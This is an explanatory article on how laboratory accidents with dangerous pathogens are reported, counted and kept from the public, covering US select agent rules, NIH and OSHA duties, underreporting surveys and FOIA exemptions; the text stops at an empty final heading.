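# Secrecy and disclosure about laboratory accidents, high-risk pathogen research and pandemic threats

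## Laboratories, incidents and who gets to know

Laboratories that study infectious disease keep toxins and live bacteria and viruses, and their workers sometimes prick themselves with needles, spill cultures or lose a vial. Debates about secrecy and disclosure concern who learns of these incidents, and who learns which laboratories hold dangerous microbes, which risky experiments governments have approved and what officials expect of the next pandemic. Most of this information reaches someone, but little of it reaches the public, and specialists disagree about how much should. Much of the argument is about American rules because the United States has the best-documented system for regulating the work.

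### Biosafety, biosecurity and the four levels

Biosafety means the practices and equipment that protect workers, the community and the environment from accidental infection or release, such as a cabinet that draws air away from the worker's face. Biosecurity means the measures that protect biological materials and knowledge from theft, loss or deliberate misuse, such as freezer locks and background checks on the people who hold the keys. The two overlap a good deal. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats them as a continuum, with inventories, access controls and training serving both.

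Biosafety and biosecurity place conflicting demands on information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sets out the main elements of American practice in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026). They include promptly notifying higher authorities after an exposure and keeping inventories, security plans and newly developed methods confidential. A single institution has to do both, often for material in the same freezer.

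Containment has four biosafety levels (BSL), each adding to the precautions of the one below. The example microbes here come from a training lesson by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Level | Microbes it suits | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Lab coat, gloves, eye protection, open bench |
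| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if inhaled, swallowed or in contact with skin | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Safety cabinet for any step that splashes or makes a mist |
| BSL-3 | Spread through the air and potentially lethal | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Safety cabinet for all work, sometimes respirators |
| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne spread, life-threatening, often with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Airtight rooms, filtered exhaust, often a full-body suit |

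The biosafety level depends on the planned work as well as the microbe, since growing a pathogen in bulk is riskier than testing one swab. The CDC manual that defines the levels, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes itself as an advisory document. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no overarching federal law backs laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties outside the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run this program, which covers pathogens and toxins on a US list of those posing a severe threat, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Anyone holding these "select agents" must register with the government. The program had 230 registered sites at the end of 2024, of which 181 had approval for BSL-3 work and eight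 for BSL-4.

### Words for what goes wrong

An incident is any event in a laboratory that caused, or could have caused, an exposure, infection or escape. An incident that could have done harm but did not is a near miss. Definitions vary, which matters when comparing totals. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010) arranged safety events as a pyramid, with hazards at the base, incidents in the middle and accidents at the top, and used "incident" only for events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In that scheme, a worker who falls ill has had an accident, whereas WHO also counts the illness as an incident. GAO focused on the lower layers because accidents are too rare, and investigators reach them too late, to teach much about their causes, while near misses are common and workers have less to fear in admitting them.

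A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a worker catches through laboratory work. Two microbiologists died of such infections in July and December 2000, both caused by *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Investigators then searched for earlier laboratory-acquired infections with the same bacterium and found 14 that nobody had reported, eight of them fatal. GAO judged that earlier reports might have prevented the two deaths. Nobody can show that either microbiologist would have changed technique, but 14 cases would have been a strong argument for doing so.

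The word "release" can mislead newspaper readers. On *APHIS/CDC Form 3*, which is used to report releases to the Federal Select Agent Program, it means a worker's exposure to a select agent, or the agent's passage outside the primary containment barrier. A bite from an infected mouse or a spill beside the safety cabinet counts, even if nothing leaves the building. The program received 273 reports of releases for 2024 and found that 231 involved occupational exposure. None led to illness. Unregistered sites sent 190 of the reports. These include hospital laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent.

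### How knowledge travels, and where it stops

The worker is the first to know of an incident, and the information can then pass in turn to a supervisor, the institution, a regulator or funder, the legislature and finally the public. Workplace procedures govern the early steps. In the practice that GAO summarised in 2026, an exposed worker tells the occupational health provider at once, the provider alerts the supervisor and safety staff, and the institution has a "chain-of-notification" in place for informing its management and any relevant authorities.

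That reporting chain ends with the authorities, and disclosure beyond them needs its own law or policy. Two acts of 2002 require the health and agriculture secretaries to tell Congress each year the "number and nature" of the thefts, losses and releases that laboratories have reported. They can do this without naming a laboratory. Judicial Watch, a campaign group, obtained the report for 2020, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021), through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone request federal records, but one of its exemptions shields much of what select agent laboratories report. The public has had yearly totals without requesting them only since June 2016, when the program published its first annual report, announced in CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*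 (2016).

Information about a laboratory incident can be lost at any step between the worker and the public, and the remedy depends on where it is lost. If a worker washes a cut and says nothing, or a supervisor decides that the paperwork isn't worth it, the incident goes unreported and no regulator can act on it, however strong its powers. If the institution files a full report but the regulator doesn't publish it, the regulator can inspect the laboratory and demand repairs, but neighbours, journalists and other laboratories using the same technique know nothing about the incident. Promising not to punish workers could lead to more reports without making any of them public, and a law requiring the regulator to publish would cover only the incidents that were reported.

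A laboratory-acquired infection can go unrecorded as such without anyone hiding it. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* requires BSL-3 precautions but is not a select agent, so a worker who catches tuberculosis from a culture does not trigger a report to the select agent program. State disease registries generally do not record where an infection came from. The case might appear in a journal, but as GAO pointed out in 2010, somebody would first have to recognise the infection as laboratory-acquired, think it scientifically interesting, write it up and get it past peer reviewers.

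Registered sites sent the Federal Select Agent Program 83 release reports for 2024, roughly one for every three sites. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a low figure means that laboratories are careful or that they leave releases unreported. Workers who distrust the usual reporting chain can bypass it, because the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments take confidential reports about select agents from anyone. They have received no more than five a year since 2015, which could likewise mean that there are few problems or that few people report them.

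### One needlestick, link by link

An invented case illustrates how information about an accident can be lost as it is passed on. In January 2024, a university technician is infecting mice with *Francisella tularensis*, a select agent that causes tularemia, in a BSL-3 laboratory. A mouse twists, and the needle goes through two gloves into her thumb.

The lab worker who had the accident knows more about it than anyone else ever will. She knows that the device for restraining the mice has been broken since autumn, that she was in the tenth hour of her shift, and that a colleague had the same accident in November and told nobody.

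Her supervisor knows about the needle, the mouse and the time because she tells him. He also knows the device was broken, and he has a reason not to mention it because he put off replacing it.

The university's records are split among different offices. Its clinic has her medical record, which includes the antibiotics she took. The safety office has a written account, and the institutional biosafety committee, the local body that reviews work with genetically modified or hazardous biological material, may have one too. None of them has been told what happened in November.

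The regulator receives the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*, which has a checkbox for "Needle stick/Sharps". The program's instructions, *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, also call for the agent and strain, the protective equipment, the number of people exposed, any infection, the medical follow-up, the root cause, the corrective action and a timeline. The record is detailed, but the university's responsible official signs it, so the root cause is the university's own conclusion. "Sudden movement by animal" would be true but might leave out other causes. If the strain is genetically modified and the university has funding for such research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NIH's guidelines also apply, and the NIH may receive a separate account.

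Congress gets a larger total. The report it received for 2018, which Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs* made public, listed 193 releases, 66 of them from registered sites, and no resulting illness.

The public waits until the 2024 annual report is released, on September 10, 2025 according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. In that report, the technician is one of 273. It lists needlesticks as a possible cause but doesn't count them, and its totals for releases name no university, city or microbe. Other laboratories with the same type of holding device know about as much as the general reader, although some version of the lesson may reach them through the program's workshops and webinars on safe practice.

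### Five kinds of information

The needlestick concerns only one of the things that people mean when they complain of secrecy, or defend it, in this field. There are at least five:

- Incident reports, such as the one on the technician's thumb.
- Which site holds which pathogen. The Federal Select Agent Program keeps a national database with the name and location of every registered site, the agents it holds and the people with access to them. What it publishes is aggregate: 36% of sites are academic, for instance, and *Brucella* species are among the agents that sites register most often.
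- Reviews of proposed experiments. Local committees do most of this work. Federal reviewers look at some gain-of-function research of concern, meaning research that changes a pathogen in ways that could make it more dangerous to people. A few select agent experiments also need federal permission in advance. The program received two such requests in 2024, both for making botulinum toxin by genetic engineering, and approved both. Its annual report does not identify the applicants.
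- Scientific methods and results. Journals publish these as a matter of course, so here it is the decision to withhold that needs a special reason. The usual one is that the paper would be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.
- Pandemic warnings and plans. Governments and health agencies hold these, often with no laboratory involved, and the fear is more of frightening the public than of equipping an attacker.

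An argument that works for one of these may fail for another. A thief could use a list of freezers and their contents, but would probably have little use for the share of needlesticks that happen while workers are injecting mice. Real documents mix the categories. A completed Form 3 is an incident report, but it also gives the institution's name and address, the lead scientist's name and the exact strain, and so discloses what the site holds. Anyone who wants to publish the incident information has to decide what to do about those details.

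### Three positions

Supporters of secrecy on security grounds argue that a record of what each site keeps and how its defences have failed would help thieves and terrorists, so it should be available to officials who need it but not to the public.

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that people describe their mistakes frankly only when nobody can use their account against them. They want reports to go to a body that knows the reporter's name but keeps it from employers, regulators and the public, and that circulates the lessons.

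Supporters of public disclosure for accountability argue that people who live near laboratories and pay for them carry part of the risk, and so have a right to see the record. They add that an institution has less reason to correct its failures if it can keep them private.

Much of the disagreement is over facts. One question is whether publication helps attackers, and the answer could easily differ between a current inventory and an old account of a torn glove. Another is whether publication discourages workers from reporting. Confidentiality loses most of its purpose if they would report just as often with their laboratory's name in the newspaper, but if they would stop, disclosure rules would produce a less complete record. A third question is whether and how publication improves safety. Other laboratories can learn from an account with the names removed, but neighbours need the name before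 they can press for repairs. Finally, publication may alarm people needlessly. A reader who sees "273 releases" without the definition will probably picture microbes drifting over a town, and the three camps differ on whether to publish less or explain more.

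## Why laboratory workers and institutions do not report

Rules on secrecy and disclosure apply to records, and many laboratory accidents are never recorded. In the invented needlestick case, a colleague had the same accident in November and told nobody, and real laboratory workers describe doing much the same. In the few places where researchers have measured underreporting, workers left between a third and a half of their accidents unreported. Those figures come from volunteers and cover accidents ranging from spilled cultures to a head-butt from a horse, so they are a poor guide to high-containment laboratories.

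### How a worker decides

Laboratory workers usually decide privately and quickly whether to report an accident. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 technicians, postdoctoral researchers and laboratory heads who work with infectious agents at BSL-2, the level of most hospital and university laboratories. (A workplace with a "just culture" punishes recklessness and intentional wrongdoing but not honest errors.) One participant's employer had no system for reporting incidents. Two had managers who encouraged reports. The other twelve had a reporting system, but people used it only for incidents they themselves judged serious.

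Participants kept quiet mostly because they worried about how other people would react or be affected. A report could bring blame on the whole team, make the reporter look clumsy or cost someone a job. One participant feared repercussions from reporting a senior colleague. The forms were complicated, and another participant said the safety department responded to reports by emailing new rules without explaining what had gone wrong. Some organisations also had a "zero incident" policy. Such a policy makes every report count as a failure, so the easiest way to meet the target is to record fewer incidents.

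In one case a colleague took HIV samples out of a liquid nitrogen tank without wearing goggles, and the vials burst and splashed the colleague's eyes. Drugs started within three days can prevent an HIV infection, so the accident needed to be reported at once. The colleague was afraid of a scolding and hesitated to tell even the supervisor, and the participant who told Vijayan the story had to do a lot of persuading. In another case a needle went through a worker's glove during an experiment with dengue virus. The worker felt a scratch but found no mark on the skin and said nothing, although the protocol called for a report.

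Blaming a person can also hide the cause of an accident. In one participant's laboratory, senior colleagues taught newcomers to balance the centrifuge by filling the tubes by eye instead of weighing them. When the centrifuge exploded, colleagues blamed the last person who had used it. The laboratory then set up a booking system, which only a few people used, and nobody corrected the habit that had probably caused the explosion.

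Vijayan recruited the participants through personal contacts and paraphrased their answers, so "twelve out of fifteen" is not an estimate for laboratories in general. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how common that reasoning is.

Better data are available for Belgium. *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of two anonymous online surveys covering 2007 to 2012. One went to safety staff at 206 companies and public institutions, 119 of which answered. The other went to 873 employees at 26 sites that handle the microbes most often involved in laboratory-acquired infections, and 417 answered. According to respondents, workers voluntarily reported 65% of incidents and did not report the other 35%. In 66% of the unreported cases, the worker thought the incident was too minor to report and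 the clean-up was sufficient. Fear or shame was a factor in 29%.

*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) compared workers' recollections of accidents with their employer's records. The researchers interviewed 53 of the 134 animal handlers at an institute of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, a Brazilian health research body. The handlers recalled 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019, and the researchers found records of 16 but not of the other 13 (45%). The handlers thought that only 11 had gone unreported, so in two cases either somebody misremembered or the record was lost. None of the five scratches they recalled was recorded as a scratch, though one may have been recorded as a cut. Nearly a third of the handlers worked with monkeys or other primates, whose scratches can transmit infections.

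In Kenya, 56 of the 89 laboratory staff who had been through an incident (63%) said that they had reported it, according to *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*. Only 25 of the 116 staff surveyed worked somewhere with a reporting system, so many of those reports must have been informal. In Mogadishu, 82% of hospital laboratory staff said that they report accidents when asked about their usual practice, according to *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals*. The wording of the question probably affects such figures, because people are likely to judge their habits more generously than their response to a particular accident.

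Biosafety officers, who run institutions' safety programmes and receive many of the reports, put more weight on fear. Manheim surveyed 60 of them for *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, using the mailing list of ABSA International, a biosafety association. Forty-nine agreed that workers have significant reasons not to report. Of those 49, 59% named loss of funding, 51% loss of a job, 51% the difficulty of reporting and 49% social pressure. The officers were describing other people's motives. One guessed that workers report far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of incidents with the most dangerous pathogens.

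Officers and interviewees stress fear, while workers filling in questionnaires mostly say that the accident was too minor to report. Eight of the 14 Brazilian handlers who had not reported an accident gave that reason, and none mentioned punishment. For a worker who honestly thinks a scratch doesn't matter, a clear list of what to report would help more than a promise not to punish anyone. But "too minor" is also a more comfortable answer to write down, especially on a questionnaire that the employer has authorised, and a worker who fears a scolding has good reason to conclude that the accident was minor. The dengue worker may have done this, and probably could not have said whether the fear or the belief that the accident was minor came first.

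Workers probably cannot judge reliably how serious an incident is. Willemarck and colleagues asked respondents to name the riskiest thing they did, and checked whether the answers gave the organism, the task and the route of infection. Only 13% of employees and 14% of safety staff covered all three. This is a harsh test, since even the survey's own sample answer (injecting mice with lentiviral vectors) does not state a route. The infections that respondents described are stronger evidence. Nobody knew how the microbe had got in for 60% of them, or for 95% of those caused by gut bacteria and other enteric pathogens. The infected people either had no accident that they could have noticed, or had one and dismissed it.

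Some workers may not know what to report because nobody has taught them. In June 2008, biosafety professionals across the United States answered a survey on training and incident reporting. Three-quarters said that a safety professional gave each new laboratory worker explicit instructions on how to report. But only half of respondents with BSL-2 laboratories, and 59% of those with BSL-3, said that their institution required biosafety training for cleaners or maintenance workers, who may well be the ones to find a cracked tube.

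Reporting habits can change, though slowly. A supervisor in Vijayan's study said it took two to three years of encouragement before the team stopped seeing reports as negative. Team members now file reports without prompting but still leave out small things. Aviation had a similar problem until regulators wrote protection for honest mistakes into law, which took 15 to 20 years, according to the aviation workers Vijayan interviewed.

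### What an institution stands to lose

An institution may not have to pass on what its workers report. In Manheim's survey, 63% of the officers said reports do not usually leave the institution. Even among the 41 who oversaw BSL-3 laboratories, only 14 sent reports to a national agency and 12 to a state or local one. Much of this breaks no rule. Just two of the 60 officers said the law required them to keep records of near misses, and 33 said keeping them was purely an internal policy.

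Managers can lose a lot by volunteering more information. Manheim mentions legal liability and bad publicity, and one of his respondents complained that outsiders judge an incident without hearing the full story. Manheim and Lewis (2022) add reprimands and lost funding in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. A report may also bring inspectors, and one of Vijayan's participants thought people kept quiet partly to spare the department an investigation. A university that wants to build a high-containment laboratory also needs its neighbours to accept it.

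Manheim argues that admitting imperfection harms an institution far less than it benefits the public. He may well be right, but the institution bears all of the harm and gets only a small share of the benefit, most of which goes to other laboratories and people living nearby. A conscientious dean could therefore agree with him and still not disclose an accident. Workers often share the institution's interest in not reporting. The officers named loss of funding as a deterrent more often than loss of a job, and the two are hard to separate in a laboratory that depends on grants.

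Boston University's experience in 2004 could be read as an argument for either openness or silence. Three of its laboratory workers caught tularemia from a strain they thought was harmless. The university broke the law by delaying its report to the authorities, and newspapers covered the delay in January 2005. Manheim and Lewis think the infections would have attracted little notice if the university had reported them on time or never reported them at all.

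Manheim's sample probably leaves out the worst cases. He estimates a response rate of under 9%, and nearly all the respondents who gave a country were American. He also points out that laboratories with lax policies are the least likely to employ an officer who answers surveys. No respondent listed a BSL-4 laboratory, but seven left the question blank, including the only two with more than 100 people working at BSL-3. Manheim suspects that some of the seven left it blank on purpose.

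Some institutions fail to report accidents because they do not know that they must. A Belgian decree of 1999 requires employers to notify the labour ministry's regional offices of any accident that may have released a biological agent capable of causing serious illness. When Willemarck and colleagues wrote their report, nobody had ever done so. Only about 40% of the safety staff knew of the decree. But four institutions that knew of it and described infections among their workers had not reported those infections either.

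Institutions may also fail to report infections because the responsible people have not heard of them. In the Belgian surveys, safety staff at 119 institutions described 26 infections, while ordinary employees at 26 sites described 68. All but one of those 26 sites had taken part in both surveys. Biosafety officers, prevention officers and occupational physicians from the same institution answered the same questions, yet no two of them mentioned the same infection. Biosafety officers who reported their hours spent an average of 15% of a full-time job on biosafety.

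Governments are reluctant to report for similar reasons. *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, from Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, lists intrusive scrutiny, embarrassment and reputational damage, and notes that no country wants to appear among the "hotspots" for diseases escaping from laboratories. Many countries require no reports at all, Chatham House (2023) found in a paper on accidents worldwide. Thailand's veterinary diagnostic laboratories, for example, had neither a legal duty to report staff infections nor a mechanism for reporting them, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries*. In *Investment in biosafety and biosecurity*, Blacksell, Summermatter and colleagues (2023) propose a transparent global reporting system that assigns no blame,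 which would probably have to protect countries as well as technicians.

### Counting the infections that did become known

Several researchers have tried to count the infections and escapes that came to light anyway. The American microbiologist R. M. Pike compiled the oldest large collection, of 3,921 laboratory-acquired infections. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018) describes Pike's collection and adds a count for the region. The most recent worldwide tally is in a review in *The Lancet Microbe*, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives its totals.

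| Count | Years | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike's collection | 1935–1974 | Infections, mostly American, published or not | 3,921 |
| Manheim and Lewis | 1975–2016 | Accidental or deliberate events with pathogens usable as weapons or needing similar safeguards | 71 |
| Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell | 1982–2016 | English-language reports of infections in the Asia-Pacific | 27 |
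| Willemarck and colleagues, literature | 2000–2012 | Infections worldwide, from 47 published reports | 309 |
| Willemarck and colleagues, surveys | 2007–2012 | Infections described by Belgian laboratory and safety staff | 75–94 |
| *Lancet Microbe* review | 2000–2021 | Published infections and escapes worldwide, 8 of them fatal | 309 |

The two totals of 309 match by coincidence and cover different periods. Manheim and Lewis's total is much smaller mostly because of what they chose to leave out. *Salmonella* and *Brucella* account for 253 of the 309 infections that Willemarck and colleagues found in the literature. Manheim and Lewis's list has no *Salmonella* and only some of the brucellosis, but it includes the anthrax letters of 2001 and cattle that caught foot-and-mouth disease.

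The often-repeated figure that only 64% of known laboratory infections were published comes from Pike's collection. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell give the number of published cases as 2,465, or 63% of the total, but Willemarck and colleagues give 2,465 as the number of cases that occurred in the United States. One of these descriptions is probably wrong. Even if 64% is right, it leaves out the infections Pike never heard about, so the true share that reached print must have been lower.

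The Belgian surveys suggest that it can be much lower. Before them, only three infections in Belgium since 2000 had been published. The surveys found at least 75 in about five years, or 15 to 20 a year. Willemarck and colleagues started with 140 infections mentioned by 76 respondents, then compared the anonymous answers to remove duplicates and misunderstandings. They may have removed too many or too few, and respondents said that a link to the laboratory had been proved in only about 45% of cases. But even if half the infections came from somewhere else, the surveys would still have found far more than had been published.

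Manheim and Lewis also take from the Belgian report a figure of about 1,000 incidents a year in which an exposure could have occurred. This figure is much less reliable, because many respondents described incidents as "daily" or "monthly" instead of counting them, and Willemarck and colleagues extrapolated from the 27 cases in which safety staff had given an exact number. Leaving out the people who wrote "daily" probably makes the estimate too low. But most of the incidents were spills, some of which can't have exposed anybody, and the total includes hospital diagnostic laboratories as well as research laboratories.

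The lists of known events depend heavily on where people have looked. Of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events, 28 date from 2003 to 2006. A campaign group called the Sunshine Project requested accident records from many American universities for exactly those years, and reports to the Federal Select Agent Program also begin in 2003. American research on dangerous pathogens also expanded quickly after the 2001 anthrax letters, so there may really have been more accidents. The list is not enough to separate the two explanations. Manheim and Lewis call it a lower bound, and they found that an earlier review of the medical literature contained only three of their events. The review covered only American cases from 2006 to 2015, but that includes about two dozen of the 71 events, so three is still very few.

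Differences in reporting also distort comparisons between countries. Of the 27 Asia-Pacific reports that Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell found, 21 came from Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, and two each came from China and India. Australia had the most, but this doesn't show that its laboratories are the most dangerous in the region. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell searched only in English, and they think poorer countries in the region are underreporting, partly out of fear of stigma and partly because the rules differ.

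Reviewers disagree even about well-known accidents, such as the escape of SARS from a virology institute in Beijing in 2004. Manheim and Lewis record two infected researchers and either six or eleven infections in the community, depending on the source. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell list eight cases altogether, while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists four cases for China and dates them to 2003. Manheim and Lewis put the laboratory at BSL-2, and another account puts it at BSL-3.

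Turning any of these counts into a rate requires knowing how many people did how much work with each microbe, which hardly anyone records. Willemarck and colleagues asked 118 institutions to estimate the hours their staff had spent handling each organism that had infected someone, and 26 replied. From just three responses, they estimated that technicians doing research on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, had 6.3 infections per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a technician who handled the bacterium full-time would catch dysentery about once a month.

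Canada comes closer to a usable incident rate because every licensed laboratory there must report its incidents to the Public Health Agency. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) draws on 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022. Its rates still cover only incidents that a worker chose to mention and an institution then reported.

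## What US laboratories must report, and why the reports stay out of view

The United States has no equivalent of Canada's single reporting agency. An American laboratory's duty to report an accident depends on the microbe, whether it was genetically modified, who funds the institution and who employs the injured worker. A laboratory may have to report a needlestick to several authorities or to none, and the public's chance of reading the report depends on which authority received it.

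### Who must report what

The Federal Select Agent Program has the strictest reporting rules. Anyone who has a select agent, registered or not, must notify the program immediately of a theft, loss or release. The program's statute, listed in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution.

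The NIH's rules cover many more microbes, but only in genetic research. They apply to institutions that receive NIH support and work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, which in practice includes most genetically modified microbes. Under NIH's current *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions have 30 days to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses. They must immediately report an overt exposure at BSL-2 and even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. These duties also cover such research at the institution that NIH did not fund. Judicial Watch's *NIH Lab Incident Reports* (2022) includes a Mayo Clinic report on work the clinic had funded itself. The laboratory told the clinic's biosafety office on March 26, 2020 about an incident that had happened on February 10.

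The institution, its biosafety committee, its safety officer and the lead scientist share the duty to report to the NIH, so each can easily leave it to another. According to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), the institution can decide which of them files, and one report is generally enough. In 2014 a whistle-blower alleged that the University of Louisville had knowingly failed to report incidents, and the university then found three that it should have reported to the NIH. Its biosafety officials had known of some for as long as six months. A vice president blamed confusion over who had the authority and responsibility to report, and the NIH found no wilful violation. Virginia Tech's *IBC Incident Reporting Policy* requires the supervisor to complete an accident report immediately, and sensibly encourages the injured worker to fill it in if the supervisor is slow.

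Workplace-safety reporting depends on harm to the worker, regardless of the microbe. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to log injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, and to report work-related deaths within eight hours and hospital admissions within 24 hours. Federal OSHA does not cover state and local government employees, so a technician at a state university has this protection only if the state runs its own approved plan, which Texas, for example, does not.

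State health departments require doctors and clinical laboratories to report listed diseases in order to stop infections spreading, not to trace accidents. A few cities regulate laboratories directly, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has had an ordinance on recombinant DNA since the 1970s.

| System | Whom it covers | What they must report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Anyone with a listed agent | Every theft, loss or release, immediately | Yearly totals |
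| NIH Guidelines | Institutions with NIH support that do recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA research | Exposures immediately, other significant problems within 30 days | Individual reports, through FOIA |
| OSHA | Private and federal employers, and state employers in some states | Deaths within 8 hours, hospital admissions within 24 | Citations that follow an inspection |
| State disease reporting | Doctors and clinical laboratories | Listed diseases | Case totals |

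### Work that no system covers

Suppose a company uses its own money to study the virus that causes MERS, a severe respiratory disease. The virus is not a select agent, and the company has no NIH support. If an employee pricks herself with a contaminated needle and stays well, the company need not notify any federal agency. If she falls ill, a doctor may report the disease to the state, and the company would have to report a hospital admission to OSHA, but those reports would concern her illness, and nobody would have to explain how the accident happened.

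Even a publicly funded laboratory may not have to report an accident to either program. For example, a university with large NIH grants might infect mice with an ordinary strain of *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. The strain is neither a select agent nor genetically modified, so neither program requires a report of a needlestick. If a colleague in the same room had inserted a foreign gene into the strain, a needlestick with the modified strain would require an immediate report to the NIH.

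Nobody knows how much work falls into these gaps. GAO has warned since 2007 that no single agency tracks the number or location of the country's BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. USA Today's reporters identified more than 200 of them for a 2015 investigation, which the Virginia television station 13News Now carried as *Inside America's secretive biolabs*. They also found that most state health departments, which would have to respond to an outbreak, knew little about these laboratories' research or safety records.

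### The 2002 statute, clause by clause

Congress wrote the secrecy rules in 2002, after the anthrax letters, to keep attackers from learning who held dangerous pathogens. Subsection (h) of the statute forbids certain federal agencies to release five kinds of record under FOIA:

- Registration and transfer papers. The ban extends to information derived from them if it shows where a registered site is, who runs it or which agents it holds.
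- The national database of registered sites, and any similar compilation, as far as it reveals details of particular sites.
- The portions of any record that describe a site's own security measures.
- Notifications of a release, theft or loss.
- The portions of an inspection report that identify a site or its agents, if the agency determines that publishing them would endanger public health or safety.

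The ban on disclosing release notifications under FOIA is unconditional. An official can withhold a laboratory's name from an inspection report only after deciding that disclosure would be dangerous, and must then consider the rest of the report separately. A release notification is exempt in full, without any such decision. The program could therefore publish a critical inspection report that names the laboratory, if it saw no danger, but could not answer a FOIA request with an anonymous account of a torn glove.

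A parallel act covers agricultural agents. The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* page reproduces its text, which has the same five parts as the human-health act. For inspection reports, the agricultural act's test is whether release would endanger animals, plants or products made from them. Congress backdated the human-health act's disclosure ban to April 1996, when an earlier law on transfers of dangerous agents took effect.

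The rest of subsection (h) limits the ban. It covers the departments of health, justice, agriculture and transportation, and other federal agencies that receive the protected information or are themselves registered, but not states, universities or companies. Agencies keep whatever authority or duty they already had to release summaries and statistics. The ban gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress, or from anyone entitled to it under another federal law or a treaty. Other FOIA exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal privacy, still apply, so repealing subsection (h) would not make every record public.

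Two other parts of the statute require officials to pass on information. If a registered site reports a release outside its biocontainment area, and the health secretary finds a threat to public health, the secretary must notify state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. Since December 2022, the secretary has also had 72 hours to notify two congressional committees of any release, loss or theft at a federal laboratory, giving the laboratory's name and the circumstances. The secretary must then update the committees on the remedy within 14 days. No equivalent rule covers universities and companies, which make up most of the registered sites outside government.

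Officials have sometimes kept more secret than the law clearly requires. By 2015 the CDC had expelled two laboratories from the program and refused to name them. The USDA said that the law made all its records of fines secret, and released a spreadsheet with almost everything blacked out, including the dates. Fines are not among the five protected kinds of record, although naming a fined laboratory would usually reveal that it was registered. Yet after news came out that a bacterium had escaped from a BSL-3 laboratory at the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Louisiana, the CDC itself announced that it had suspended the center. The CDC explained that it weighs the public's right to transparency against the risk of helping attackers. If it could do this for Tulane, some of its silence about other laboratories is a choice.

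### What a neighbour can learn from the totals

Someone who lives beside a registered laboratory can see the program's yearly totals, but they are easy to misread. The program's one-page summary for 2024 lists 230 registered entities and 273 reports of releases, which looks like more than one release per laboratory. It doesn't mention that unregistered sites sent 190 of the reports.

In the full report, the Federal Select Agent Program judged that 42 of the 273 releases carried minimal or no risk of exposing a worker. Its breakdown of the workers who received medical attention implies that all 42 came from registered sites, which leaves those sites with about 41 real exposures. These led to medical checks or treatment for 69 people, out of 8,902 with approved access to select agents. The other 876 people who received medical attention were at unregistered sites, almost five per report, probably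 because a culture on an open bench can expose everyone in the room. Most registered laboratories go through a year without reporting an exposure, and the reported exposures rarely make anybody ill.

She can't find out whether her own laboratory is one of the 41, whether it was also one last year, or whether the microbe passes between people. Ricin and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus are both select agents, but only the virus could start an epidemic. Because the list has no names, outsiders also can't notice when a large institution never reports.

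The program's reassurances also depend on definitions. It states that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories. The statement doesn't cover infections with pathogens outside the program's rules, which have killed at least two workers in that time. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a scientist at the University of Chicago, died of plague caught from a weakened strain that the program had excluded from its rules. Richard Din, who was 25, died in 2012 after catching *Neisseria meningitidis*, which isn't a select agent, in a laboratory at a San Francisco veterans' hospital. OSHA investigated because Din had died, and found that he and his colleagues had been handling the bacteria on open tabletops.

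It also states that there have been no outbreaks of animal disease. In 2008, however, a cow in a disease-free herd in Louisiana caught *Brucella* from a nearby university laboratory. In 2014 the bacterium that escaped at Tulane infected several monkeys, including two that lived in outdoor cages. One cow is not an outbreak, and the CDC and Tulane thought the bacterium had spread only inside buildings, but a reader would want to know about both cases.

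### Texas A&M and the state records law

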